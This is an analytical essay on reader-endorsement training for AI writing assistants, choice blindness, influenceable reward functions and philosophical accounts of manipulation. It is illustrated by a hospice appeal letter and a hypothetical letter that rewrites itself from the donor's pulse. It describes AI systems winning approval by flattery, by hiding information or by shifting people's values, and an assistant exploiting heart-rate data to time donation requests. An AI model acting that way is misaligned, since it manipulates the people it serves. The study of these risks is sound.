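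People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, and no more than 26% even counting every suspicion they voiced afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found these explanations as confident and detailed as the ones for real choices. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

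As with choices between faces, people often fail to notice when their moral opinions have been switched. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with twelve statements, for instance that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. A slip of paper then peeled off the form and reversed two of the statements, so that "forbidden" became "permitted". When people read their answers aloud, they noticed about 41% of the reversals at once. In all, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked the end of the scale.

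Wu (2026) ran the version of this experiment closest to AI training in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty online workers each completed twenty trials, picking the better of two chatbot answers. In four of the trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers reported 9% of these swaps. One worker chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

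A reader who says that draft A won them over with its last line may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. That is a problem for a developer who collects endorsements and relies on readers' reasons to separate serious objections from mere embarrassment.

Giving reasons can also change what people think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people political questions and secretly moved some of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. They then asked half the participants only to confirm the answers and the other half to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. Their attitudes were still shifted a week later, considerably more so among those who had argued for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. So if a developer asks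 readers to justify their first reaction to the hospice letter, the justification may produce the endorsement that the developer collects a week later.

### Silence and blindness

Some of these people may have noticed more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer experiments with 64 people, measured their pupils and tested their memory afterwards. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported the swap. Some had assumed that they pressed the wrong key, and others that the swap was part of the experiment.

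The result was weaker with faces, where participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Some of those identifications may have been guesses. Real blindness to the swaps probably explains part of the original finding, and politeness or confusion the rest.

Wu argues that the distinction doesn't matter for training, since a false label does the same damage either way. It does matter for questionnaire design, because a developer can make it easier for readers to complain but can't help them notice what they have missed. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and people detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) ran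 a similar experiment in Argentina. Unlike the Swedish team, they found no change in how people meant to vote, and people were less confident in the altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration. Asking readers how sure they are may therefore also help.

Choice blindness is also less of a threat when people care about the difference. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. A donor who learns that the charity invented the daughter doesn't need to remember an earlier preference to object. The danger is greater when a developer compares two honest drafts that readers like about equally, and mistakes there can seriously harm training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of answer pairs that were closest in quality, the reward model learned almost nothing, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences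 did much less harm.

### A letter that changes its judge

A text can change the values that a reader later uses to judge it, so even perfect self-knowledge would not be enough to make that judgement trustworthy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that a person's reward function, which scores an AI system's actions by what that person wants, never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, partly in response to the system. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he comes to believe them and wants more. No way of running the system is best by both his earlier and his later standards.

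The hospice letter could have a similar effect. Suppose a retired teacher gives small amounts to several charities and thinks none of them should lie to raise money. Draft B makes the teacher cry and give. Over the next year the teacher volunteers at the hospice and comes to believe that care for the dying matters more than strict honesty in a letter. When the charity admits it invented the daughter, the teacher is content and would happily have written the letter. The table gives made-up scores for the three things the charity could have sent.

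| What the charity sends | Score by the teacher's earlier values | Score by the converted teacher's values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Draft A | 2 | 1 |
| Draft B | −5 | 8 |

Write *R* for the score that a person with values θ gives to a letter *x*. The teacher's values are θ₀ before any letter and θₓ after reading letter *x*. A developer can then choose the letter that does best by one of two standards:

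$$\text{earlier: } \max_x R_{\theta_0}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{later: } \max_x R_{\theta_x}(x)$$

Suppose draft A leaves the teacher's values unchanged. Draft A then scores higher by the earlier standard, 2 to −5, but draft B scores higher by the later one, 8 to 2, because draft B changes the teacher's values so that the teacher approves of it.

Carroll and colleagues warn that judging a system by the values people end up with gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. They consider ordinary training on human feedback similar, since people judge answers after reading them, and a model can win approval by flattering them or hiding information. Reflective endorsement also relies on judgements people make after reading, though after a longer wait.

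An assistant that follows readers' earlier wishes can fail them too. If the reader who twice put down the widower story, and was grateful for it months later, had said beforehand that they wanted no stories about bereavement, the assistant would never have written it for them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving earlier wishes can also make people miserable. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, longs to be a poet but hates the life once an assistant helps him become one.

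The converted teacher and the grateful reader have the same scores, because each was against the text before and in favour of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's intuitions about an example can reverse when someone changes the story but keeps its mathematical structure. They also assume complete knowledge of what a person would want at every stage, so better surveys would not remove the difficulty. Each of the eight objectives they compare either rewards bad influence or is so cautious that it can leave the system with no permitted action.

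The two readers differ in how their values changed. The teacher's conversion began with a lie, whereas the story led its reader to a conversation they had reason to value. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but a developer has to consider it separately, because neither reader's score shows how their values changed.

### Timing and respectable taste

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) satirize attempts to settle such questions with a single metric in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* Their dialogue is set at Gamaface, an imaginary company that guides three billion people through their days and needs something to optimize. Harald, a user researcher, proposes minimizing regret, which users would report by looking back over a timeline of their activities and rating how well each matched their ideal self. Randy, a libertarian colleague, objects that people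 don't want to live like saints. Nichola, the ethicist, adds that someone who regrets a choice might have regretted the alternative even more.

Nobody can consult a reader's ideal self, so the developer has to choose when to ask the actual reader, and in what mood. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether the latest answer should count, or an average over a day, a week or a year. The reader of the widower story might say no that evening and yes in the spring. A donor who received draft B might be furious on the day of the disclosure but have forgotten the letter a year later, so almost any letter will look harmless if the developer waits long enough.

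A developer could instead train a model to predict what readers would say after ideal reflection, but the predictions would then depend on the developer's own idea of ideal reflection. Lyngs and colleagues describe an earlier example of this problem. In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman argued that computers should correct users' mistakes and "Do What I Mean", and critics replied that his systems did what Teitelman would have meant rather than what the user meant.

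Optimizing for endorsement is open to the objection that it favours writing people are proud to have read. The Gamaface executives also quarrel over this when they debate whether to replace people's cat videos with poetry. Someone who laughed helplessly at a farce may have little good to say about it a week later. A horror fan may feel obliged to disapprove of the gore when talking to a researcher. Most readers of self-help books began Marquis's interviews by defending themselves, which suggests that this pressure is real. It probably affects judgements of stories about grief less, since sad literary fiction is respectable, but a recently bereaved reader may need far more than a week to judge one.

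Some of the bias comes from the wording of Harald's question, which mentions an ideal self. The endorsement protocol's question doesn't mention one, so a horror fan can say yes without claiming that the story did them any good.

Comparing like with like also helps. Reward models learn from the difference between two scores, so if embarrassment takes *c* points off every horror story, it has no effect on a choice between two of them:

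$$(r_A - c) - (r_B - c) = r_A - r_B$$

This fails if readers are more embarrassed by gorier drafts, because the tamer draft then gains an advantage. Over many rounds, the assistant would learn to write horror that doesn't frighten anyone.

Lyngs and colleagues regard clicks and time spent as clearly worse measures than the alternatives, and suggest letting people choose how a system infers what they want. An app that publishes fiction could offer its readers that choice, but a charity that writes to strangers could not.

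### What better questions can repair

Disclosing that the daughter is invented addresses the case of the donor who is content with draft B only because they believe she is real. The protocol also shows readers both versions, so they don't have to remember which one they liked and are less vulnerable to the kind of trick that Johansson and colleagues played. But disclosure doesn't help with the converted teacher, who already knows the daughter is invented and approves.

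Asking readers again later exposes answers that depended on a passing mood or never reflected an opinion at all. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from data used to train AI models, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. However, a consistent answer may still be a product of the text. The attitude shifts that Strandberg and colleagues produced were still present a week later, the same interval the endorsement protocol uses. They also cite a study in which altered preferences for faces did not last that long, so the right interval may depend on the subject. Whatever the interval, the developer should ask readers for reasons only after their last verdict.

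To find out whether the letter changed readers' standards, the developer has to ask about those standards before sending it. The question can be general, such as whether a charity may invent details about a patient. If the teacher says no in January and yes in December, a group that received no letter would show how often answers change over the year anyway. The developer should compare the recorded answers instead of asking readers whether they have changed their minds, since many of Hall and colleagues' participants did not notice a reversal of their own opinion. Only half of the readers should get the early question, because it may make them more wary of the letter and because, as Kanwal and Tran note, asking people about a preference helps to shape it.

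When a reader's earlier and later standards agree, the developer doesn't have to choose between them. The most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' objectives extends this idea by allowing an action only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. In the table, draft A passes this test but draft B fails. The widower story also fails for the reader who wanted nothing about bereavement, so the rule prevents that reader's gratitude as well as the teacher's conversion.

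Readers who never received the letter can judge it by standards it has not changed. The developer would describe the letter and its methods to them and ask whether they would want to receive it. This resembles another of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, which uses the values people would have had if the system had not influenced them. Asking these readers is a good check on an appeal letter, because people can object to an invented child without having been moved by her story. It works badly for fiction, since a summary of the widower story gives little idea of what reading it is like. And if most charities used assistants trained in the same way, the developer would struggle to find anyone whose standards such letters had not already affected.

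The developer can give more weight to a reader's refusal to endorse a letter than to an endorsement, because politeness, the wish to defend a donation and the influence of the letter itself all push readers towards saying yes. Suppose 90% of readers say they are content with a fair letter and 60% say the same of an exploitative one. If the two kinds of letter are equally common, one reader's yes raises the chance that the letter is fair from 50% to 60%, while one reader's no raises the chance that it is exploitative from 50% to 80%.

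The same rule would worsen the bias towards respectable writing. Embarrassment makes readers more likely to reject horror stories. If 40% of them reject a good horror story and 60% reject a bad one, a refusal raises the chance that the story is bad only from 50% to 60%, so it is no stronger evidence than an endorsement. Readers' reasons can help, even if people sometimes invent them, as long as the developer can check them against the text. The complaint that the charity made up a child is either true or false, whatever led the reader to make it. If a reader says only that they shouldn't enjoy this kind of thing, the developer has nothing to check in the story.

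## When emotional craft becomes manipulation

If a donor complains that the charity invented a child, a developer can check whether it did. A complaint that the letter "played on my feelings" is harder to assess, because draft A, the honest version of the hospice letter, does that too. To distinguish the two drafts on principle, a developer needs an account of what makes emotional influence manipulative.

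### Influence without argument

Writing can move readers without argument and without manipulating them. Walt Whitman's elegy for Abraham Lincoln, "O Captain! My Captain!", doesn't argue that his death was a loss, yet readers who grieve as they read it have not been tricked. So it is too broad to define manipulation as any influence other than rational argument or outright coercion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives everyday counterexamples to the claim that all non-rational influence is manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can influence smokers who learn nothing new from them. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask their listeners to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Wearing a smart suit to a job interview is also non-rational influence, since the employer learns little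 from it about how the candidate behaves on an ordinary day.

One repair is to count some emotions as part of reason. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) notes that philosophers have long regarded some feelings, such as a negative reaction to injustice, as rational responses to the world. But someone still has to decide which appeals to emotion are rational, and that was the original question. Another repair is to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that bypasses thought altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That definition is too narrow. The donor who receives draft B reads about the daughter, thinks about her and decides to give, so even draft B would not count as manipulation.

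Some philosophers defend a good deal of emotional influence that they are willing to call manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often valuable, with courtship as her main example. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. These defences carry less weight for an appeal letter, because two people on a first date can both flatter each other and will learn more if they keep meeting, whereas a donor only gets the letter. Marcia Baron takes a more moderate view and holds that there is a presumption against manipulation. The presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as when a play works on the audience's emotions or an athlete feints, and where it does apply, a greater good can outweigh it.

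The widower story and the two drafts are three cases for testing more exact accounts of manipulation, and a fourth involves sensors. Suppose the charity publishes draft A as a web page, and a donor opens it while wearing a smartwatch that shares its data with the page. The assistant rewrites each paragraph just before the donor reaches it, adding more of whatever has raised the donor's pulse so far, and shows the donation button when the pulse peaks. Every sentence is true. The donor once ticked a box to share data from the watch but doesn't know that the page uses it. The fundraiser approved the system but never sees the text donors receive.

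### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that one person can operate in another, each with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to their situation. People should most want to do what they believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from the setting that they, the manipulator, consider ideal.

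This allows for emotional appeals. Noggle imagines a person who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give the suffering its proper weight. This isn't manipulation, even though it isn't an argument, because the speaker is trying to bring the listener closer to the ideal. Likewise, Draft A isn't manipulative if the fundraiser thinks the patient's story deserves the pity it arouses.

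The hospice charity could still manipulate donors with draft A, even though every sentence in it is true. One of Noggle's examples of manipulation is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high share of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. The hospice charity would be doing the same if it sent draft A while concealing a fact like that. Draft B is a plainer case of manipulation, because the fundraiser wants donors to believe in a daughter who does not exist and to feel guilt that the fundraiser knows they don't deserve. The widower story's author, by contrast, thinks grief is the right response to what happens in the story and doesn't try to make anyone believe that the widower is real.

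Noggle's closest example to the letter that changes with the donor's pulse is Satan's temptation of Christ. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both statements are true, but the remark is manipulative because Satan wants hunger to override Christ's judgement. A fundraiser does something similar if he installs the pulse system so that people who had settled on ten pounds will give fifty against their better judgement. But a fundraiser who sincerely believes the system helps each donor feel the right amount of pity is not manipulating anybody, whatever the donors experience.

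Many people will find that last verdict hard to accept, and Noggle discusses a harsher version of it. On this account, a racist who sincerely believes that people ought to fear another group does not act manipulatively when he stirs up that fear. The same would be true of a fundraiser who sincerely believed that everyone who throws the letter away has left the patient to die alone. Noggle replies that manipulation is like lying. Someone who earnestly preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, even though what he says is false. The racist is still to blame for being a racist, and may be worse than someone who only pretends to be one.

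That explains well what the influencer is to blame for. It is less useful to the reader, whose guilt is equally undeserved whether the fundraiser is sincere or cynical. It also gives a developer little to inspect, since the same letter can be manipulative from one sender and not from another. Noggle accepts that outsiders can rarely tell whether a message is manipulative, and concludes that people should learn to examine their own intentions.

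### What the reader cannot see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. It affects people in a way they are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think it works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that digital systems are good at finding those weaknesses because they collect so much data.

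The web page was a hard case for Noggle's account, but on theirs it is the clearest case of manipulation. Donors couldn't learn from the page that the system uses their pulse to choose the next paragraph, and the system looks for the moment when they are least likely to say no. Draft A in its fixed form is not manipulative on their account. Anyone can see that a hospice appeal aims to move people, and a reader who hasn't noticed how a run of short sentences does it could notice on a second reading. The same is true of the widower story.

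In Draft B, the daughter and the midnight deadline work only because the charity hides the truth about them. But it doesn't hide the purpose of the line implying that anyone who doesn't give has left the patient to die alone.

Guilt trips of this kind are the main counterexample to the hidden-influence account. People can know that someone is trying to make them feel guilty and still feel guilty and act on it. Nagging and peer pressure are usually just as obvious. Jongepier and Klenk set out several replies. Defenders of the account can say that the manipulator need only intend to hide the influence, even if the attempt fails, or that people may know about an influence in the abstract but lose sight of it while enthralled. They can also class open guilt trips as a weak form of coercion.

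The second reply is too broad, because it would count anyone absorbed in a good novel as a victim of manipulation. The third is more convincing, since the guilt line does attach a penalty to refusal, as a threat does. But a developer who screened letters only for hidden influence would let that line through. Noggle's 2025 work covers the guilt line by treating all manipulation as getting people to make mistakes. A mistake can be a false belief or a choice people make against their own better judgement, such as donating to a charity to relieve their guilt after deciding they can't afford to.

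### Not caring about reasons

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment. She doesn't care about it herself, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have accepted sound arguments for a true conclusion, so it is difficult to say which lever she has moved away from its ideal setting. Noggle could answer that she has misled them about her own convictions, but that doesn't quite explain the sense that there was something wrong with the way she used the arguments.

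Michael Klenk, who co-wrote *Online manipulation*, has an account that does explain it. He holds that manipulators want to produce an effect in someone and don't care whether their method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act that way. The politician used good arguments because they won votes, and she would have used bad ones if they had polled better.

An assistant that has learned only from readers' heart rates is in the politician's position, since it will switch from draft A to draft B as soon as B scores higher. On Klenk's account, a fundraiser who picks draft A only because it tested best, and would have sent draft B just as readily, is manipulating donors. A fundraiser who picks it because it tells donors what the hospice does for patients is not, even though the donors receive identical letters. Negligence works similarly, since a driver who runs a red light is negligent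 even if he hits nobody.

Entertainment is a harder case for the account. A comedian wants people to laugh and rarely worries whether the joke reveals a reason to laugh. A ghost story writer may care only about frightening people. If disregard for reasons is enough for manipulation, both are manipulators, and the definition is nearly as broad as the one under which elegies were manipulative.

A defender of Klenk can reply that good authors supply reasons within the story. When the widower finds his wife's reading glasses in a coat pocket, the reader's sadness is a response to that. Critics call a film "manipulative" when it doesn't do this, for example when the violins swell over a death that the plot has given viewers no reason to mourn. The defender may have to accept that the comedian is manipulative but deny that this is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk themselves suggest that artists who set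 out to produce an effect may manipulate people without doing anything even slightly wrong.

### The reader's own interests

Anne Barnhill starts from much the same ideals as Noggle but makes two changes. Her definition depends on the effect on the person as well as the manipulator's aim, so a failed attempt is not manipulation. It also requires that the person fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is typically bad for them, or likely to be bad for them in the circumstances.

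Draft B meets both conditions, since donors give money because of a child who doesn't exist. Draft A also costs donors money, but it doesn't manipulate them, because their pity fits the facts. The pulse-driven letter may manipulate some donors and not others. It manipulates someone who gives away their rent money at the peak of their distress, but not someone whose pity stays in proportion. The charity would have no way of knowing which donors it had manipulated.

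The awkward cases are those in which manipulation helps the person manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and the friend was probably right to do it, but an honest way of stopping her would have been preferable. Barnhill's wording allows for this case by including the word "typically", since false beliefs and manufactured fears usually harm the people who have them, even if they didn't harm her.

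The same reply applies to the retired teacher who came to approve of draft B after a year of volunteering at the hospice. That year may have been happy, but letters like draft B typically leave donors worse off. The reply is weak because what "typically" happens depends on which lies we compare draft B with. Lies that get money out of strangers typically harm those strangers, but lies that lead lonely people to take up volunteering may not harm them.

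### Where the verdicts part

| Account | Widower story | Draft A | Draft B | Draft A rewritten from the donor's pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle: trying to lead someone astray | No | No, if the fundraiser thinks the pity is deserved and conceals nothing relevant | Yes | Only if the fundraiser wants to push donors past their own judgement |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | No | No | Yes for the daughter and the deadline, no for the guilt line | Yes |
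| Klenk: disregard for reasons | No, if the story earns its effects | No, unless the fundraiser chose it only for its effect | Yes | Yes, if only the pulse decides what donors read |
| Barnhill: falling short, against one's interests | No | No | Yes | Only for the donors it leads astray |

On all four accounts, draft B is wrong, and the story and the fixed version of draft A can be acceptable. A developer who only wanted to stop an assistant from inventing children would not need to choose among the accounts. The accounts differ on the version that uses the pulse, which contains no false sentences, so whether it is manipulative depends entirely on how its sentences reach the donor.

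In later work, Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition of manipulation. She argues that it is more useful to find the feature of an influence that prompts the accusation and ask whether that feature is a problem. The letter that responds to the pulse has three such features.

### What the pulse adds

Human fundraisers also read emotions. A fundraiser sitting across from a donor may slow down when the donor's eyes fill with tears, and choose that moment to mention a standing order. But the donor can see the fundraiser watching, and can compose their face, ask where the money goes, or say they need to talk to their husband.

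The web page uses the heart rates of the donors who read it. Few people can hold down their heart rate, though most can keep a straight face for a minute or two. Donors could withhold the data by taking off their watches, but only if they knew there was a reason to.

Donors also can't see how the signal is being used. If they know that a charity has chosen its saddest case, they can allow for that and give a bit less, but they can't do this for a paragraph that appeared because of their own pulse. People in the virtual-reality experiment with hidden sensing couldn't allow for it either until the researchers told them about it. And because every donor gets a different letter, donors can't compare what they read, a journalist can't quote it, and the charity's trustees can't approve it in advance.

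The last feature is timing. Michael Cholbi has argued that manipulators can exploit people whose self-control is worn down by getting them to form intentions at odds with their considered values. Psychologists now dispute how much self-control wears down with use, but the system writing the letter could find a donor's weaker moments even without that effect. Suppose a donor's mother died in a hospice last month, and the donor's pulse jumps at the word "morphine". The system has no information about the mother, only the pulse reading, so it writes more about morphine. A human fundraiser who learned the reason would probably stop.

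Pulse data are a poor guide to what people feel, and a system that mistakes annoyance for pity will often write the wrong thing. On Barnhill's account, such mistakes reduce manipulation, because a failed attempt doesn't count as manipulation. On Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, they make no difference, because both object to what the influencer intends or disregards.

A notice at the top of the page could tell readers that the text changes with their heart rate and offer a switch to turn this off. That would deal with the secrecy and let donors withhold the signal, but it would do less about timing. People can give in to a guilt trip even when they recognize it, so a grieving donor who had read the notice might still give more than they could afford.

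### Manipulation without a manipulator

So far the fundraiser has manipulated people, using the assistant as an instrument. Philosophers usually assume that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the assumption with an apology Baron made up, in which someone says sorry for manipulating a friend but adds that they didn't mean to and hadn't realized they were doing it. The apology sounds strange because people expect manipulators to know what they are doing. If the assumption is right and a language model has no intentions, the model can make the fundraiser's manipulation more effective but cannot manipulate anyone itself.

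This is no obstacle for draft B. The fundraiser reads it, knows the daughter doesn't exist and sends it anyway, so the intention is there. But nobody at the charity reads the pulse-driven letter before the donor does. Suppose the assistant arranges true details about empty chairs and unopened post so that donors conclude the patient has no family. In fact the patient has three sons, and the suggestion would have appalled the fundraiser.

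To call this manipulation on Noggle's account, someone would have to show that the assistant is trying to lead the donors to a conclusion it considers false, or to make them feel more pity than it considers warranted. People disagree about whether current models have such beliefs and aims. An assistant could also learn the trick without them, just because such arrangements raised heart rates during training.

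On Klenk's account, a developer can show that a system is manipulative just by showing that it is indifferent to reasons. If the system chooses paragraphs only by their effect on the pulse, their truth and relevance play no part in the choice. The developer can test this by offering the system two details that raise the pulse equally, one true and one false. A system that is as likely to use the false one is indifferent to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a simpler system of the same type, an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases, votes or time on the site. It could easily end up with tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had picked them.

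Disregard may seem to require a mind, as intention does. Thunderstorms frighten people with no regard for reasons, but nobody calls them manipulative. One difference is that the assistant's paragraphs are selected for their effect on donors, while storms aren't selected for their effect on people. Another answer is that the developer was negligent, because they built a system to influence people and took too little care over how it would do so. Some philosophers say instead that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like".

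It is doubtful that manipulation requires a conscious intention, even in humans. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to. Whether the word "manipulation" applies matters little to the donor, but tracing the fault to the developer is useful in practice because the developer can change the system.

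### What readers of fiction agree to

People who buy a horror novel agree to be frightened, and their fear doesn't depend on any false belief about the real world. They also agree to be misled about parts of the plot. An unreliable narrator may fool them for two hundred pages, and they would be annoyed if someone told them the truth early.

In their constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was going on. By this definition, a detective story does not deceive its readers, because they would still want to be tricked if they had the trick explained in general terms.

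That agreement covers only the world of the story. Suppose a doctor in the widower story says, wrongly, that hospices routinely shorten patients' lives with morphine and hide it. Readers know that the author invented the doctor, but many will assume the author researched the medical claim. If the author knows the claim is false and wants readers to believe it, readers have not agreed to that deception, and few would if asked. Some may later refuse pain relief for a dying parent. The author can still give the claim to a character the story shows to be paranoid, or set the book in an alternative history where readers expect the background to be false.

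Readers of a memoir agree to less invention than readers of a novel do. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* (2003) became a bestseller as a memoir of addiction. After it emerged in 2006 that Frey had made up or exaggerated parts of it, including time in jail, the publisher offered refunds. Readers would have had no reason to complain about the inventions if the same text had been sold as a novel.

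Agreeing to be frightened also doesn't mean agreeing to every method. Someone who knowingly puts on a sensor to play interactive fiction has accepted that the story will respond to their body, but a person opening an ordinary e-book hasn't agreed to let it search their heart-rate data for a private phobia.

### The developers' rules

The constitution allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions if the appeals are "accurate and relevant". Those conditions closely resemble Noggle's ideals for beliefs and emotions. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also may not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications, which would rule out the empty chairs and unopened post. The constitution describes manipulation in general as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Philosophers have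 struggled to say what counts as bypassing reason, so accuracy and relevance are probably easier to apply.

However, these rules cover only what Claude sincerely says for itself. A letter it writes for a fundraiser falls under its rules on avoiding harm, which require it to weigh the harm against the benefits, including the creative value of the work. Claude should consider how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and how directly Claude would be causing it. Draft B would do each donor fairly little harm, but it would reach many people, none of whom agreed to be deceived and some of whom are recently bereaved.

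Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for things that nobody asked it to do. If the fundraiser wanted a moving letter and Claude added the daughter unasked, it could not justify her by citing an instruction. If it also failed to mention that she was invented, it would have misled the fundraiser too, so the honesty rules would apply again. Those rules might also apply to the letter that follows the donor's pulse, because the assistant writes that letter directly to the donor. If the donor counts as one of Claude's users, the ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses protects them in their own right.

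For fiction, the constitution recognizes both the value of dark material and the risk that people will use a story as cover for a harmful request. It suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same request and choose the best response to all of them. Most people who want a fraudulent charity's appeal letter for a novel are presumably novelists, and a swindler among them would gain little because they could write the letter themselves. If the request also includes a space for bank details and a version sized for printing, more of the thousand people probably intend to use the letter for fraud.

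The 2025 *Model Spec* ruled out using OpenAI's models for targeted or scaled manipulation. A letter that adapts to each donor's pulse and goes to fifty thousand people would be both targeted and scaled, so the rule would apply if the letter counts as manipulation. The October 2026 version also lists harm minimization as a core value.

### Four questions for a writer

Noggle's advice that people examine their own intentions suits writers well, because they know things about a text that no auditor can see. Before sending out something that aims to move people, a writer could ask:

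1. Does the feeling fit the facts? Readers who knew everything relevant that the writer knows should still feel much the same, and about as strongly. In fiction, the facts are those of the story, together with anything it leads readers to believe about the real world.
2. Could the writer be open about the method? One way to find out is to imagine a note to readers explaining how the passage works. Pity for a real patient would survive the note, but pity for the invented daughter would not. Surprise endings are an exception, because readers want the secret kept until they get there.
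3. Do readers have room to refuse? They should be able to stop reading or say no without a false deadline, a threat or an accusation, and with time to think.
4. Whose interest does it serve? Charities, advertisers and campaigners all want something from readers, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the more the reader stands to lose, the surer the writer should be about the other three answers.

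The widower story passes, and so does draft A if the charity is candid about where the money goes. The daughter, the deadline and the guilt line each make draft B fail, so removing only one of them would not fix it. Each sentence in the version that follows the donor's pulse may pass the first question, but the version as a whole fails the second, and a button timed to appear at the peak of distress leaves little room to refuse. The charity could fix much of this by adding the notice and the switch, keeping the button in one place, and giving donors a few days to take their money back.

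Writers who are sincere but mistaken will pass their own check. A fundraiser who believes that refusing to give means abandoning the patient will see nothing wrong with saying so. If a letter goes to thousands of people, someone outside the charity should answer the questions too, preferably someone who receives a lot of appeal letters and doesn't respond to most of them.

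## Whether systems that respond to emotion exploit it

The virtual-reality chatbot that Wei and colleagues tested is fairly close to the imagined appeal letter that rewrites itself in response to a donor's pulse. Other researchers have studied systems that respond to goodbyes, sad messages and users' approval.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate

Each of the 24 participants rated 20 statements on subjects such as education and social media, then picked four on which they had a clear view. They discussed each of the four aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot also received figures after each turn showing how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell from the equipment which conversations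 used the data. The researchers told them about the sensing only after the second conversation.

| Outcome | With heart and pupil data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness before participants knew, from 1 to 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which opinions moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which opinions moved away from it | 6 | 6 |
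| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

The 1.42-point gap in persuasiveness is large, but with so few participants the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.17 points. The counts of opinion change cover all four conversations, except for three in which the participant started out neutral.

After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the link between sensing and opinion change had weakened. One participant knew about the data by then but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". This makes it less likely that a notice at the top of a web page would protect donors, since people may think less of a message and still shift their opinions towards it.

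That comparison is weak, however, because the disclosure always came halfway through. Persuasiveness ratings dropped abruptly at that point rather than gradually, which suggests that the disclosure mattered, but participants may have been tiring of the format by their third argument. Each conversation also covered a different topic.

The main result has a more serious problem. Only in the conversations where the chatbot had the data was it also told to adapt to the participant without mentioning the signals. A preliminary test found that replies rarely looked adapted to emotion unless the model had both the data and the instructions. But that test did not measure persuasion, so a chatbot with the same instructions and a stranger's heart rate might have been just as persuasive.

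Without the sensor data, the chatbot often argued through questions, such as whether the value of art is limited to human creation. When it had the data, it more often stated its case directly, and its conversations were about three-quarters of a turn shorter. Participants may simply have found statements more persuasive than questions, and a chatbot doesn't need a sensor to make statements.

Wei and colleagues also never checked whether the chatbot inferred people's feelings correctly. It probably made many mistakes, because bodily signals are a poor guide to particular emotions. Those mistakes do little to protect donors, since a system can raise more money by responding to a donor's pulse even if it misreads the emotion behind it.

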